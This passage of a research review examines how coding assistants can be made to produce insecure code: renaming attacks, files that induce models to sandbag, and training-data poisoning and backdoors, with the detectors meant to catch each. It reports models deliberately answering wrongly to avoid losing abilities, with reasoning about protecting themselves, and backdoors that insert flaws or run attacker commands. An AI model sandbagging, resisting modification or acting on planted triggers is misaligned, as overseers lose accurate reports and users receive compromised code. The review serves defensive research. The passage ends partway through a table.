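The two teams also defined success differently. Štorek and colleagues counted a working program that failed a security test written for its task, while Chang and colleagues counted a scanner alert for one chosen weakness. Their comparison therefore shows that XOXO achieves little with few queries, but not how the two attacks would compare with the same budget and measure of success.

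If an arbitrary renaming causes a vulnerability only about once in several thousand tries, as this calculation implies, neutral names should hardly ever cause one. Most of the 6.6 percent in the neutral condition therefore probably reflects the agents' ordinary rate of flagged code on those files. The tasks and settings differ too much for this to be more than a plausible reading.

Neither headline figure measures how often an edit chosen in advance would still work on a victim's request. In their main experiment, Štorek and colleagues tailored each renaming to one prompt and did not test whether it still worked when the surrounding code changed. Chang and colleagues came closer by choosing the names in advance and then testing them in new sessions. But each session used the same file, request and model, except in the transfer and language tests and a test that added a security reminder to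 the request.

### What a reviewer would see

Neither team showed its edits to human reviewers. Štorek and colleagues measured how natural their edits were with CodeBLEU, which scores the similarity of two pieces of code. The files in the vulnerability tests scored above 98 out of 100, and the attacks changed between one and three names on average. But a file can score highly because little of it changed, even if a new name makes no sense. In the published examples, a function that writes a welcome message and another that builds a web address both received names unrelated to what they do, which a colleague might well question.

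The names in *NameTrap* probably fit their surroundings better. None of seven automated analysers found the intended weakness in the bait file, because the file doesn't contain it yet. However, the names imply something about the code that a careful reviewer could check.

Getting the assistant to read the edited code is also difficult. In *NameTrap*, the victim has to obtain a file with missing code in a security-sensitive place and ask an agent to fill it in. Chang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also spread the names through routine project clean-up or example code in a tutorial, but they tested only incomplete files. XOXO doesn't need an incomplete file, because the renamed code can be elsewhere in the project, but finding a name that worked took thousands of attempts.

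The flaws also differ in how easily a victim could find them. *NameTrap* counts an attack as a success only if Bandit or Semgrep reports a flaw in the agent's code, so a developer who runs both scanners on new code would get an alert. Štorek and colleagues detected flaws with security tests written for each task, which a victim would not normally have.

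## Experiments that induce a model to underperform on purpose

In sandbagging, a model deliberately gives a worse answer than it can produce. By contrast, when an assistant leaves out a security check because a variable was renamed, nothing suggests that it deliberately withheld a safe version. An attacker who could induce sandbagging through context would not have to search for a fragile prompt, because the model would introduce the mistake itself.

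A drop in score doesn't show whether a manipulation confused the model or made it underperform on purpose, since in both cases the model succeeds without the manipulation and fails with it. Researchers therefore look for reasoning in which the model works out the correct answer and then gives another. A score far below chance also suggests deliberate underperformance. On questions with four options, a confused model that guesses will be right about 25 percent of the time, so a model that is right only 4 percent of the time probably recognises the correct answers and avoids them.

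In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues told a model in the system prompt to answer wrongly whenever the correct answer might provide dangerous information. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model gave wrong answers to questions it readily answered correctly under a control instruction. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that its performance on other material held up. Meinke and colleagues gave a model a reason to underperform instead of an instruction. They gave it the goal of advancing mathematical research, but told it that it would not be deployed if more than half of its answers were correct. The model then did worse, and wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to.

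### A warning in a documentation file

In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) put the consequence of the model's score in a project file, which an outsider could plausibly edit. Three models from 2024 worked in a folder containing a set of questions and a documentation file. In the control condition, the file said that a low score would lead the developers to remove some of the model's abilities. In the second condition, a simple warning said the same about a high score. For the third, another language model rewrote that warning over several rounds to make it more effective. The table gives accuracy in percent on 600 questions per condition, or 164 for coding.

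| Task | Model | Control | Simple warning | Optimised warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8 | 99.7 | 26.5 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 97.8 | 97.8 | 4.0 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2 | 93.8 | 8.3 |
| School word problems | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 94.7 | 94.5 | 17.5 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 93.2 | 93.8 | 39.8 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 93.7 | 23.2 |
| Science and mathematics knowledge | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80.3 | 80.8 | 57.3 |
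| | GPT-4o-mini | 81.8 | 78.8 | 68.2 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 73.5 | 72.2 | 33.3 |
| Coding | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.2 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 87.8 | 54.9 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 86.6 | 86.0 | 0.0 |

The simple warning had almost no effect except on Llama's arithmetic, which fell by 4.4 points. That drop is too large to be explained by chance (z ≈ 3.9), although the paper treats the two conditions as identical.

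The optimised warning had a very large effect on some tasks. GPT-4o-mini answered only 24 of 600 arithmetic questions correctly. The questions have four options in the published example, so guessing would have produced about 150 correct answers. Confusion can't easily explain a score so far below chance, whereas Claude's 26.5 percent is about what guessing would produce.

These figures are also closer than those from the renaming experiments to what an attacker needs to know, because the wording was fixed before the final test. One file made GPT-4o-mini fail on 96 percent of the arithmetic questions, while the bait files in *NameTrap* worked in less than a third of attempts on average. It is less clear how well a file works outside the setting it was made for. According to the paper, warnings developed on arithmetic carried over to word problems without further work, but its appendix lists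 separate rounds of rewriting for word problems. Chaudhary cautions that a warning written for one model may not work well on another.

Results varied most on coding. Claude's score fell by 0.6 points, which is one problem out of 164, while Llama solved none. Chaudhary excluded a fourth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, because its scores of zero on coding and knowledge questions looked like an inability to complete the task. Llama's score of zero still counts as sandbagging because its reasoning referred to the warning.

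### The gap between intent and execution

Chaudhary investigated why the warning lowered performance less on some tasks than on others. The analysis covered questions that GPT-4o-mini or Llama had answered correctly in the control condition. A keyword search and a language model checked the model's reasoning on these questions under the optimised warning for an intention to underperform. The intent–execution gap is the share of cases in which the model showed this intention but still answered correctly.

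| Task | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4% | 8% |
| School word problems | 42% | 24% |
| Science and mathematics knowledge | 78% | 42% |
| Coding | 63% | 0% |

Chaudhary's explanation is that some tasks are easier to fail on purpose. In arithmetic, for example, a model only has to add the numbers and pick a different option. On one knowledge question, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it would choose a wrong answer to protect itself, then submitted the right one. Chaudhary attributes this to the model's knowledge overriding its plan. In a coding task, the same model planned a specific bug and then wrote correct code. But Llama failed on purpose in every coding task, so coding tasks don't reliably prevent deliberate failure.

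The measure of intent is weak because the language model that checked the reasoning counted any response that showed either strategic behaviour or only awareness of being evaluated. The published counts imply that about 3,513 of 3,521 responses qualified, including 1,097 that were correct. Because the label applies to nearly every response, it can't explain why some of them failed. The gap mostly restates the accuracy figures, and some of the correct answers may come from models that noticed the warning but never intended to act on it.

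### What a victim would notice

The effective files were openly threatening. They presented the test as an emergency and warned of permanent damage to the model, and at least one included an order not to exceed a certain score. No reviewer would accept such files as ordinary documentation, so they do not count as benign-seeming context. The simple warning was calmer, though still strange, and had almost no effect.

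Chaudhary also analysed 2,419 questions that GPT-4o-mini or Llama had answered correctly in the control condition and wrongly under the optimised warning. In 2,402 of them (99.3 percent), the chain of thought referred to the evaluation or to a strategy, and replacing it with the reasoning from the control condition restored the correct answer. The replacement test is weaker evidence than Chaudhary claims, because the control reasoning in the published example ends by naming the correct answer. The test shows that the model's answer follows its written reasoning, but it does not establish a motive for the wrong answers.

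According to the paper's abstract, sandbagging also occurs when the chain of thought shows no trace of awareness. Only about three of the 2,419 cases fit that description, all from GPT-4o-mini. Such sandbagging would matter a great deal for deniability, but three cases are too few to establish that it occurs, especially since the classifier could have missed an indirect phrase. Indirect phrasing was common on some tasks. In 21.3 percent of GPT-4o-mini's failures on word problems, the keyword search found nothing and only the language model detected the strategy.

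The failures wouldn't have been much use to an attacker either, because Llama's programs failed their functional tests, which a developer would notice at once. The experiment did not test whether a warning can make a model write code that works but is insecure.

### Obeying an order or acting on a motive

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, question what such experiments demonstrate. Van der Weij and colleagues told their model to answer wrongly, and it did. That result doesn't rule out the much less worrying explanation that models tend to follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues extend the criticism to research on AI scheming, which examines whether models secretly pursue their own goals. They argue that many of these studies lack adequate control conditions and rely on contrived stories that push the model towards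 the behaviour in question. They do not argue that scheming is impossible.

When a file in the context makes a model underperform, the type of attack depends on why the model does so. If it is obeying an instruction in the file, the file is a prompt injection. If it is responding to a consequence it has read about, a calmly worded file that contains no instruction might also work, and would be harder to recognise as an attack.

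One of Chaudhary's three arguments against the instruction-following explanation is that the models ignored the simple warning, even though it also contained a score limit. But that warning only described what would happen above the limit, whereas at least one optimised file contained a direct order, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an order.

Another argument is that the models wrote in their reasoning about protecting themselves rather than following directions. But the files described them at length as being in danger, so a model playing along with the story would write the same thing.

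Contrary to the last argument, one experiment suggests that a model following instructions would not comply equally on easy and hard tasks. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three small models to underperform deliberately, without any threat. Llama 3 8B changed 74 percent of its physics answers but only 49 percent of its psychology answers.

Other evidence is mixed. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks the sandbagging results of Meinke and colleagues are evidence of what models are inclined to do, not only of what strong prompting can make them do. *Systematic Sandbagging Evaluations on Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a follow-up to that work, varied the stated consequence of a high score. Accuracy was 18 to 24 percent with the consequences that lowered it most, which restricted the model's autonomy or abilities, and 96 to 97 percent with those that lowered it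 least, which improved its abilities. Without goal-directed reasoning, the effect was weaker and average accuracy was 63 percent. Accuracy clearly depended on the consequence, but it had almost no correlation with the model's own rating of how significant the consequence was (r = −0.027), which is hard to reconcile with the model weighing what it stands to lose.

Chaudhary's experiment lacked two conditions that would help settle the question: a calm file that simply orders a low score, and a file as alarming as the original but with no order or score limit.

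### Auditors who did not know which models were sandbagging

Chaudhary could compare each failure with a correct answer from the same model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the investigators had no such comparison. A red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests unless the input contained a password, a kind of hidden trigger. The other three were harmless, though two of those had odd habits. A blue team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how any of the five had been made.

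The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also retrain the models. The table gives its stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Actual behaviour | Before retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
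| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. The rules required at least 90 percent confidence for a correct accusation, so the team probably exaggerated some of its figures, but the direction of its errors is clear.

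Reading transcripts misled the team. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, and the team found nothing suspicious in them. An automated reader flagged the harmless Baobab, partly because its score of 49.9 percent was so close to half. Yew was a copy of the team's harmless reference model, altered only to appear larger. The team expected a large model to do better, so it mistook Yew's ordinary failures for deliberate ones.

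Most of the team's predictions in the first phase came from changing the prompt, which was no more reliable. The team tried to draw out hidden ability with worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, but harmless models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones. Probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, pointed to Cedar on many tests. But they also reacted to other models' harmless habits, and the team didn't trust the results enough to act on them.

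Retraining a model on a single correct answer worked best. It restored Cedar's performance, and a later analysis showed that it would also have raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by 35 points. But it also raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, so the team remained suspicious of Baobab even though it was harmless. Taylor and colleagues conclude that retraining is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

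The game had only one blue team, and both sandbagging models came from Llama 3.3 70B. The red team had trained the behaviour directly into them, so they could sandbag without reasoning about it in writing, unlike Chaudhary's models. An outsider who can only edit a file can't train the victim's model, but prompts alone can produce some subtlety. In *White Box Control at UK AISI*, Bloom and Taylor were surprised by how subtly even Llama 3.1 8B could sandbag when told to. The same series of updates reports no overt signs of sandbagging in the models the institute had recently tested.

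The game suggests that even specialists with weeks to work can't reliably tell deliberate failure from ordinary failure by reading the output, which would make deliberate failure deniable. Unlike the blue team, a developer who suspects a particular file can delete it and run the task again.

### Patterns across many answers

Several newer tests look for traces that sandbagging might leave across a long series of answers. Cacioli borrowed one from clinical psychology, where a patient who scores well below chance on a memory test has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, three small models were told to underperform on questions with ten options. None scored significantly below the 10 percent expected from guessing in any of four subjects. Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi 3.5 mini largely ignored the instruction. Qwen scored as low as 2.4 percent when told to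 pick the least likely answer, so it could avoid correct answers but did not interpret the instruction to underperform that way.

Llama 3 8B did comply, by favouring certain positions in the list. In Cacioli's follow-up with 2,000 questions, it chose option E 51.2 percent of the time, and 49.9 percent after the options were rotated so that E held different content. Its overall accuracy fell from 38.0 to 21.7 percent, but it was right 72.1 percent of the time when rotation placed the correct answer at E. These results come from one small model, and nobody knows how often harmless prompts would produce the same pattern. GPT-4o-mini's 4 percent in Chaudhary's experiment suggests that larger models can avoid the correct answer itself.

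Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use a method from educational testing. It gives the probability that a model passes a question as

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. Take a model with θ = 0 and two questions with a = 2, an easy one (b = −1) and a hard one (b = 1). It should pass the easy question 88 percent of the time and the hard one 12 percent. Passing the easy one and failing the hard one is therefore about 55 times as likely as the reverse. A model that keeps failing easy questions while passing hard ones stands out, even if its total score looks normal.

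With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of normal models, this test caught 80 to 100 percent of the runs in which a prompt made a model change its behaviour on selected questions. It caught only 35 percent of the runs in which the model changed its behaviour on all of them, because a uniform change looks like a different level of ability. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier results raised detection to between 94 and 97 percent. But sandbagging here meant being unusually cautious with harmful requests rather than doing poor work. False alarms would also be a problem in practice. If 1 model in 100 were sandbagging and the test caught 90 percent of those, only about 8 percent of its alarms would be correct.

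Other detectors have done worse under stricter testing. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues examined a detector that caught 89 percent of sandbagging when honest and deceptive answers came from a mixture of models, but only 2 percent when both came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise the models instead of the deception. Anthropic found that detectors trained on some kinds of lie worked much worse on others. Asking the model directly is also unreliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), unaltered versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B gave falsely incriminating answers to 6 and 3 of 11 questions about sandbagging, respectively, though three other unaltered models gave none.

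Consistency checks have given better results. *Same Question, Different Lies* asks the same question in several ways, on the theory that a model that doesn't know the answer will show the same confusion each time, while one that is feigning ignorance has to choose how to fail each time. Lin and colleagues report that such a check caught 67 percent of sandbagging with 5 percent false alarms. *Playing Dumb* compared exam-style and casual versions of biosecurity questions and found accuracy differences of more than 50 percent in models told to sandbag.

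A developer with one flawed function doesn't have a long series of answers to examine. The developer could repeat the request in different words, but inconsistent results wouldn't identify the cause. The models that Štorek and colleagues attacked also gave different answers to equivalent inputs, with no sign that they were underperforming on purpose.

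## Experiments that plant the weakness during training

In the auditing game, the red team could make two models underperform on cue because it had trained them to. An attacker who only edits files lacks this control, and most of the renamed files in *NameTrap* failed when an agent completed them. Poisoning the training data can remove much of this uncertainty. The trigger can be an ordinary feature of the victim's own files, such as their layout, so the attacker never has to edit them.

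The hard part for an attacker is getting access to the training. Developers first pretrain a language model on text collected across the web, then fine-tune it, which means adjusting it with a much smaller set of selected examples. An attacker might post poisoned text on public web pages, publish code that someone later collects for fine-tuning, or fine-tune an open-weight model and offer the result for download.

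### Poisoning with and without a trigger

Targeted poisoning aims to make a model produce a chosen flaw in a chosen kind of task without affecting its other work. In a version called a backdoor, the attacker wants the flaw to appear only when a trigger is present, so that P(flaw | task, trigger) is close to 1 and P(flaw | task, no trigger) stays at the baseline rate. If the attacker uses no trigger, the flaw should appear whenever a user asks for that kind of task.

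In the web-page example, an assistant with a backdoor would leave out the conversion only in files with, say, a certain layout. An assistant poisoned without a trigger would leave it out of every page that greets a visitor, so an ordinary security test could reveal the problem. Only poisoning with a trigger is directly relevant to the claim about benign-seeming context, because only then does the flaw's appearance depend on the context. A trigger can also arise by accident, which is one possible explanation of the DeepSeek-R1 results.

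*AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "backdoor" more loosely, for an attack on reasoning models for code that adds explicit instructions to the victim's prompt instead of poisoning training data.

### Earlier attacks on code completion

Schuster and colleagues showed in 2021 that poisoned training files could make two early code-completion systems recommend an insecure form of encryption. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) describes how that attack could target particular developers by making the insecure suggestion only in files with something typical of their code, such as a copyright notice. But the poisoned files did not hide the insecure code, so a static analyser could detect them.

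Two attacks from 2024 addressed that problem. In TrojanPuzzle, no poisoned file contained the complete insecure code, but the attack worked only if the victim's prompt contained suitable text. CodeBreaker used GPT-4 to disguise insecure code so that static analysers and GPT-4 itself often failed to recognise it. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, found that models that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave a certain year continued to do so after safety training.

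Rubel and colleagues removed TrojanPuzzle's restriction on the victim's prompt. Their attacker can use as a trigger almost any text that is common in the victims' files and rare elsewhere, such as a company's licence comment. The victims' own files then supply the trigger, and the attacker selects the victims by choosing the text. Of the defences Rubel and colleagues tried, only fine-pruning, which removes rarely used parts of a model and retrains the rest, gave more than slight protection.

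### Code style as a trigger

Many programming teams use formatting programs that give every file the same layout. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used such a layout as the trigger. Their attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model to write insecure code in files with that layout, then publishes it as a secure coding model. Because the attacker controls the fine-tuning, they don't need to get poisoned examples into another company's data. Half of the examples in the final round were poisoned. For one of the weaknesses, that was about 9,900 out of 19,846.

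The researchers poisoned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a leading open-weight coding model in early 2025, for each of five weaknesses. Each copy then completed functions in real Python files. The table gives the percentage of files in which CodeQL, a static analyser, found the intended weakness.

| Weakness | Poisoned model, trigger layout | Poisoned model, no trigger layout | Original model, trigger layout |
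|---|---|---|---|
| Missing checks on input | 90.9 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Access to files outside the intended folder | 64.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Operating-system commands built from unchecked input | 80.9 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Cross-site scripting | 95.2 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| SQL injection | 35.3 | 1.1 | 4.2 |

The last column shows that the layout does little harm by itself. Averaged over the five weaknesses, the poisoned models wrote flawed code in 73.4 percent of files with the trigger and 5.1 percent of files without it. This 68-point gap is larger than the 19 to 25 points for the suggestive names in *NameTrap*. The attacker chose the trigger in advance and each model had one attempt per file, so these figures are close to the rates an attacker could expect.

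These results are weaker evidence of whether a developer would accept the code. An attempt counts as a success even if the finished program doesn't work. CodeQL also helped select the poisoned examples, so a developer who runs CodeQL would find the kind of flaw that was planted. In another test, on 1,000 random Python files, the model poisoned for cross-site scripting produced that weakness in 83.2 percent of files with the trigger. Most Python files have nothing to do with web pages, so the model was probably writing web code in files that didn't need it.

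Poisoning also made the models worse at coding. According to the abstract, scores on two standard coding tests fell by less than 5 percent, but the detailed results show drops of 2.5 to 11.6 percentage points. Someone who compared a poisoned model with the original could notice the drop.

To test whether the poisoning would last, Tran and colleagues poisoned a smaller model, CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, and then fine-tuned it on 8,000 secure programs. On files with the trigger, the average rate of flawed code fell only from 86.5 to 81.4 percent. They write that every rate stayed above 75 percent after this retraining, but the rate for SQL injection fell from 72.4 to 60.2 percent. The retraining used fewer examples than the poisoning, so longer retraining might do more. Asking for secure code in the prompt changed the 32-billion-parameter model's rates with the trigger by at most 0.4 percentage points.

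### Equivalent code as a trigger

Programmers can write the same instruction in several ways, for example by using one kind of loop instead of another. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, used unusual but equivalent forms as triggers. Inserting such a trigger doesn't change what the program does, and a reviewer might take the odd phrasing for a personal habit.

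They poisoned 1, 5 or 10 percent of the fine-tuning data for three models, the largest being StarCoder with 3 billion parameters. The table gives attack success rates in percent for CodeBERT, which has 125 million parameters.

| Task | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising copied code | 93.7 | 98.9 |
| Finding defects | 70.5 | 93.2 |
| Translating between programming languages | 78.3 | 96.2 |
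| Repairing bugs | 97.7 | 99.7 |

An attack on these tasks succeeds if the model produces a wrong label or an altered translation or repair. None of the tasks involves writing a new function with a hidden weakness. The defect-finding result is still relevant to an attacker, because a model that approves flawed code could help the flaw pass review. But CodeBERT found defects with only 63.6 percent accuracy before any poisoning, and the least effective triggers were counted as successful 25 to 30 percent of the time. Most of those successes were probably ordinary mistakes, so the attack had less effect than the success rates in the table suggest.

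These tests took place directly after the poisoned fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the backdoors would last through further training.

### How many documents an attacker needs

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that it takes about the same number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in models of different sizes. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In every size they tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. Researchers had previously measured the poison needed as a percentage of the pretraining data, which implied that larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more text.

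The same 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, because the largest model trained on about 22 times as much text. If the attack had depended on this percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text.

Souly and colleagues trained the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, a behaviour they chose because they could measure it during pretraining. To write gibberish, a model only has to abandon what it was doing, but to plant a subtle flaw, the attacker has to teach it to write working code with one check missing, in programs it has never seen. Gibberish is also impossible to overlook. The result shows that a small number of documents can create a dependable trigger, but a deniable flaw could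 require many more.

Smaller experiments tested two other behaviours. The trigger made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. It also made Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team only fine-tuned, comply with harmful requests. In these cases too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

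### From web pages to a finished model

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a public web page would get that far. They simulated the comments on stored copies of pages, so no real site was affected. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

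P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

With the measured values, this is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. That estimate may be too low, however. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not have the same effect.

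Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In a test by Graf and colleagues, this rewriting removed poison that produces gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the poisoned claims written in natural language. Poison that reads like ordinary prose may therefore be harder to remove.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were poisoned. They then used three further stages of training, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's machines. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program supplied by the attacker.

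The backdoor survived the clean stages. In the 4-billion-parameter model, its success rate was 92.0 percent after the first clean stage and 92.7 percent after the last, while models without the poison never issued the command. But the agent had 32 tries at each prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if any try contained the command. The 92.7 percent figure is therefore compatible with an average rate per try as low as about 8 percent, if every prompt is equally susceptible, or as high as 92.7 percent, if the agent always fell for some prompts and never for the others. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to place in the agent's context, the success rate over 32 tries was only 10.5 percent.

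A poisoning rate of 0.1 percent corresponds to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would have to try to place comments on about 380 million pages. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts with the rare string. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4 percent of prompts.

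The two studies found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor became stronger as models grew, from 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7 percent at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. About 40 percent of the effect remained at 65 million parameters and less than 15 percent at 709 million. One possible reason is that training on ordinary conversations can change a general preference, but has little effect on a backdoor if the clean data never contains its trigger. The studies also used different model sizes and measures, so the pattern may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

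A fixed command is also much simpler than a subtle flaw tailored to each program. Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether poisoned pretraining data can plant such flaws as durably as a fixed command.

### Searching the training data

If developers could find poisoned examples before training, the attack would fail at its source. One common method, spectral signatures, relies on the fact that a model converts each example into a long list of numbers, called its representation. If poisoned examples share a trigger, their representations should shift in a common direction. The method finds the direction v in which the representations vary most and gives each example x the score

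((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

where R(x) is the representation of x and R̄ is the average over all examples. It then removes the examples with the highest scores.

This works only if the poison is a major source of variation. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and their average lies a distance Δ from the clean average, the difference adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in that direction. With Δ = 3, in units where clean code has a variance of 1, this adds 1.44 if 20 percent of the data is poisoned but only 0.09 if 1 percent is. Clean code also varies in length, subject and style, so when little of the data is poisoned, v will usually point to one of those differences instead.

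In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested the method on poison without a trigger, using 1,200 training examples and three small, older models. In the best case, with 20 percent of the data poisoned, half of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found a quarter of the poisoned examples. The harmonic mean of those two shares, known as the F1 score, was 0.34, compared with 0.33 for flagging every example.

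Activation clustering records which of a model's artificial neurons respond to each example and sorts the examples into two groups, on the theory that the model uses different neurons to produce the wrong answer on poisoned examples. The method's best F1 score was 0.40. It also sorts examples into two groups when none are poisoned, and one version flagged 61 percent of the examples in entirely clean data.

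Both methods were designed for conspicuous triggers. Ye and colleagues tested activation clustering on CodeT5, a model with 220 million parameters. When the trigger was an odd string inserted into names, the method caught 99.2 percent of the poisoned examples and flagged 0.2 percent of the clean ones. When the trigger was equivalent code, it caught 16.1 percent of the poisoned examples and flagged 23.2 percent of the clean ones, which is worse than picking at random.

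Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, found better settings for spectral signatures than the usual ones in two thirds of the attacks they tried. One attack still succeeded every time after clean-up with the usual settings, but only 4.29 percent of the time with better ones. No setting was best for every attack, and a defender doesn't know in advance which attack to expect. The share of poisoned examples removed was also a poor guide to whether an attack would still work, perhaps because a few remaining examples can be enough.

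Static analysis, which examines only the training code, did best in Improta's test. With 5 percent of the data poisoned, the static analyzer Semgrep found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples but also flagged 80 clean ones. At that rate of false alarms, if only one example in 1,000 were poisoned, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. A filter that finds 60 percent of the poison also does little to stop an attacker who needs only a fixed number of documents, because the attacker could make up for the loss by planting 2.5 times as many.

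Improta measured how closely the models' code matched reference solutions, not how often it was vulnerable. The poison may therefore have had little effect on the models. If so, methods that examine the models' representations had less to detect.

### Scanning the finished model

Most users can't inspect a model's training data, but they can test the model. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a tool that needs only the model's output. The user names a weakness to look for and supplies unfinished programs in which it could occur. CodeScan adds the same possible next word to each program and lets the model continue. If the continuations share a structure, a language model checks that structure for the weakness. CodeScan then repeats this with another possible word.

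CodeScan can detect a poisoned model without the trigger, because a poisoned model given the beginning of the planted code tends to write the rest even when the trigger is absent. Yan and colleagues tested it on 84 poisoned models with 7 billion parameters, made with four earlier attacks including TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker. Attackers in these tests controlled 1 to 5 percent of the fine-tuning data. CodeScan flagged all 84 models and correctly identified the planted code in 81. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 27 clean models.

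This is far better than the methods that search training data, but the defender has to guess the type of weakness. In one test, the researchers planted three different versions of the same weakness in a single model, and the scan found only two. The method also depends on the planted flaw taking a recurring form. Tran and colleagues trained their models on many different programs with the same type of weakness, so there may be no single structure for a scan to find. Yan and colleagues did not include that attack in their tests.

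### Reliability, access and evidence

Poisoning has produced the most reliable triggers so far, but no experiment combines that reliability with easy access and a subtle flaw. Tran and colleagues planted realistic security flaws, but they needed full control of the fine-tuning, so their attack works only if the victim chooses the attacker's model over well-known alternatives. Hu and colleagues needed only to place text in the pretraining data, but they planted a fixed command that a developer could recognise or a monitor could block. An attacker targeting one company may find it easier to edit a shared file than to influence which model the company uses. Poisoned web pages also take months to affect a product, and the attacker can't choose which developers will collect them.

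When the model itself is poisoned, a reviewer who reads every file in the victim's project will see only normal formatting, because the attacker planted nothing there. The evidence is in the training data, where it can remain for years. Commercial developers seldom publish that data, but they can search it again when better tools become available. In tests by Yan and colleagues, GPT-4 detected 12 percent of the code samples that an attacker had disguised to evade it, while the newer GPT-5 mini detected 95 percent of them.

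A backdoor with a reliable trigger is easier to prove than one with a weak trigger, provided that someone thinks to test the right feature. Someone who suspected the layout in *Poison with Style* could complete ten files with it and ten without it. About nine programs in the first set would lack input checks, compared with fewer than one in the second. The gap of about 20 points in *NameTrap* would be hard to see in so few runs.

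## Reports from deployed systems and studies of human reviewers

Attacks on coding assistants through project files now occur outside the laboratory, but most documented cases rely on hidden instructions, and the rest on malicious settings. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many of these cases, and the table lists five.

| Product | What the attacker supplies | Effect | Explicit instruction? |
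|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A project configuration file | Code runs before the developer sees a trust warning | No, a malicious setting |
| GitHub Copilot | Text in source files | Copilot changes the editor's settings so that commands run without approval | Yes |
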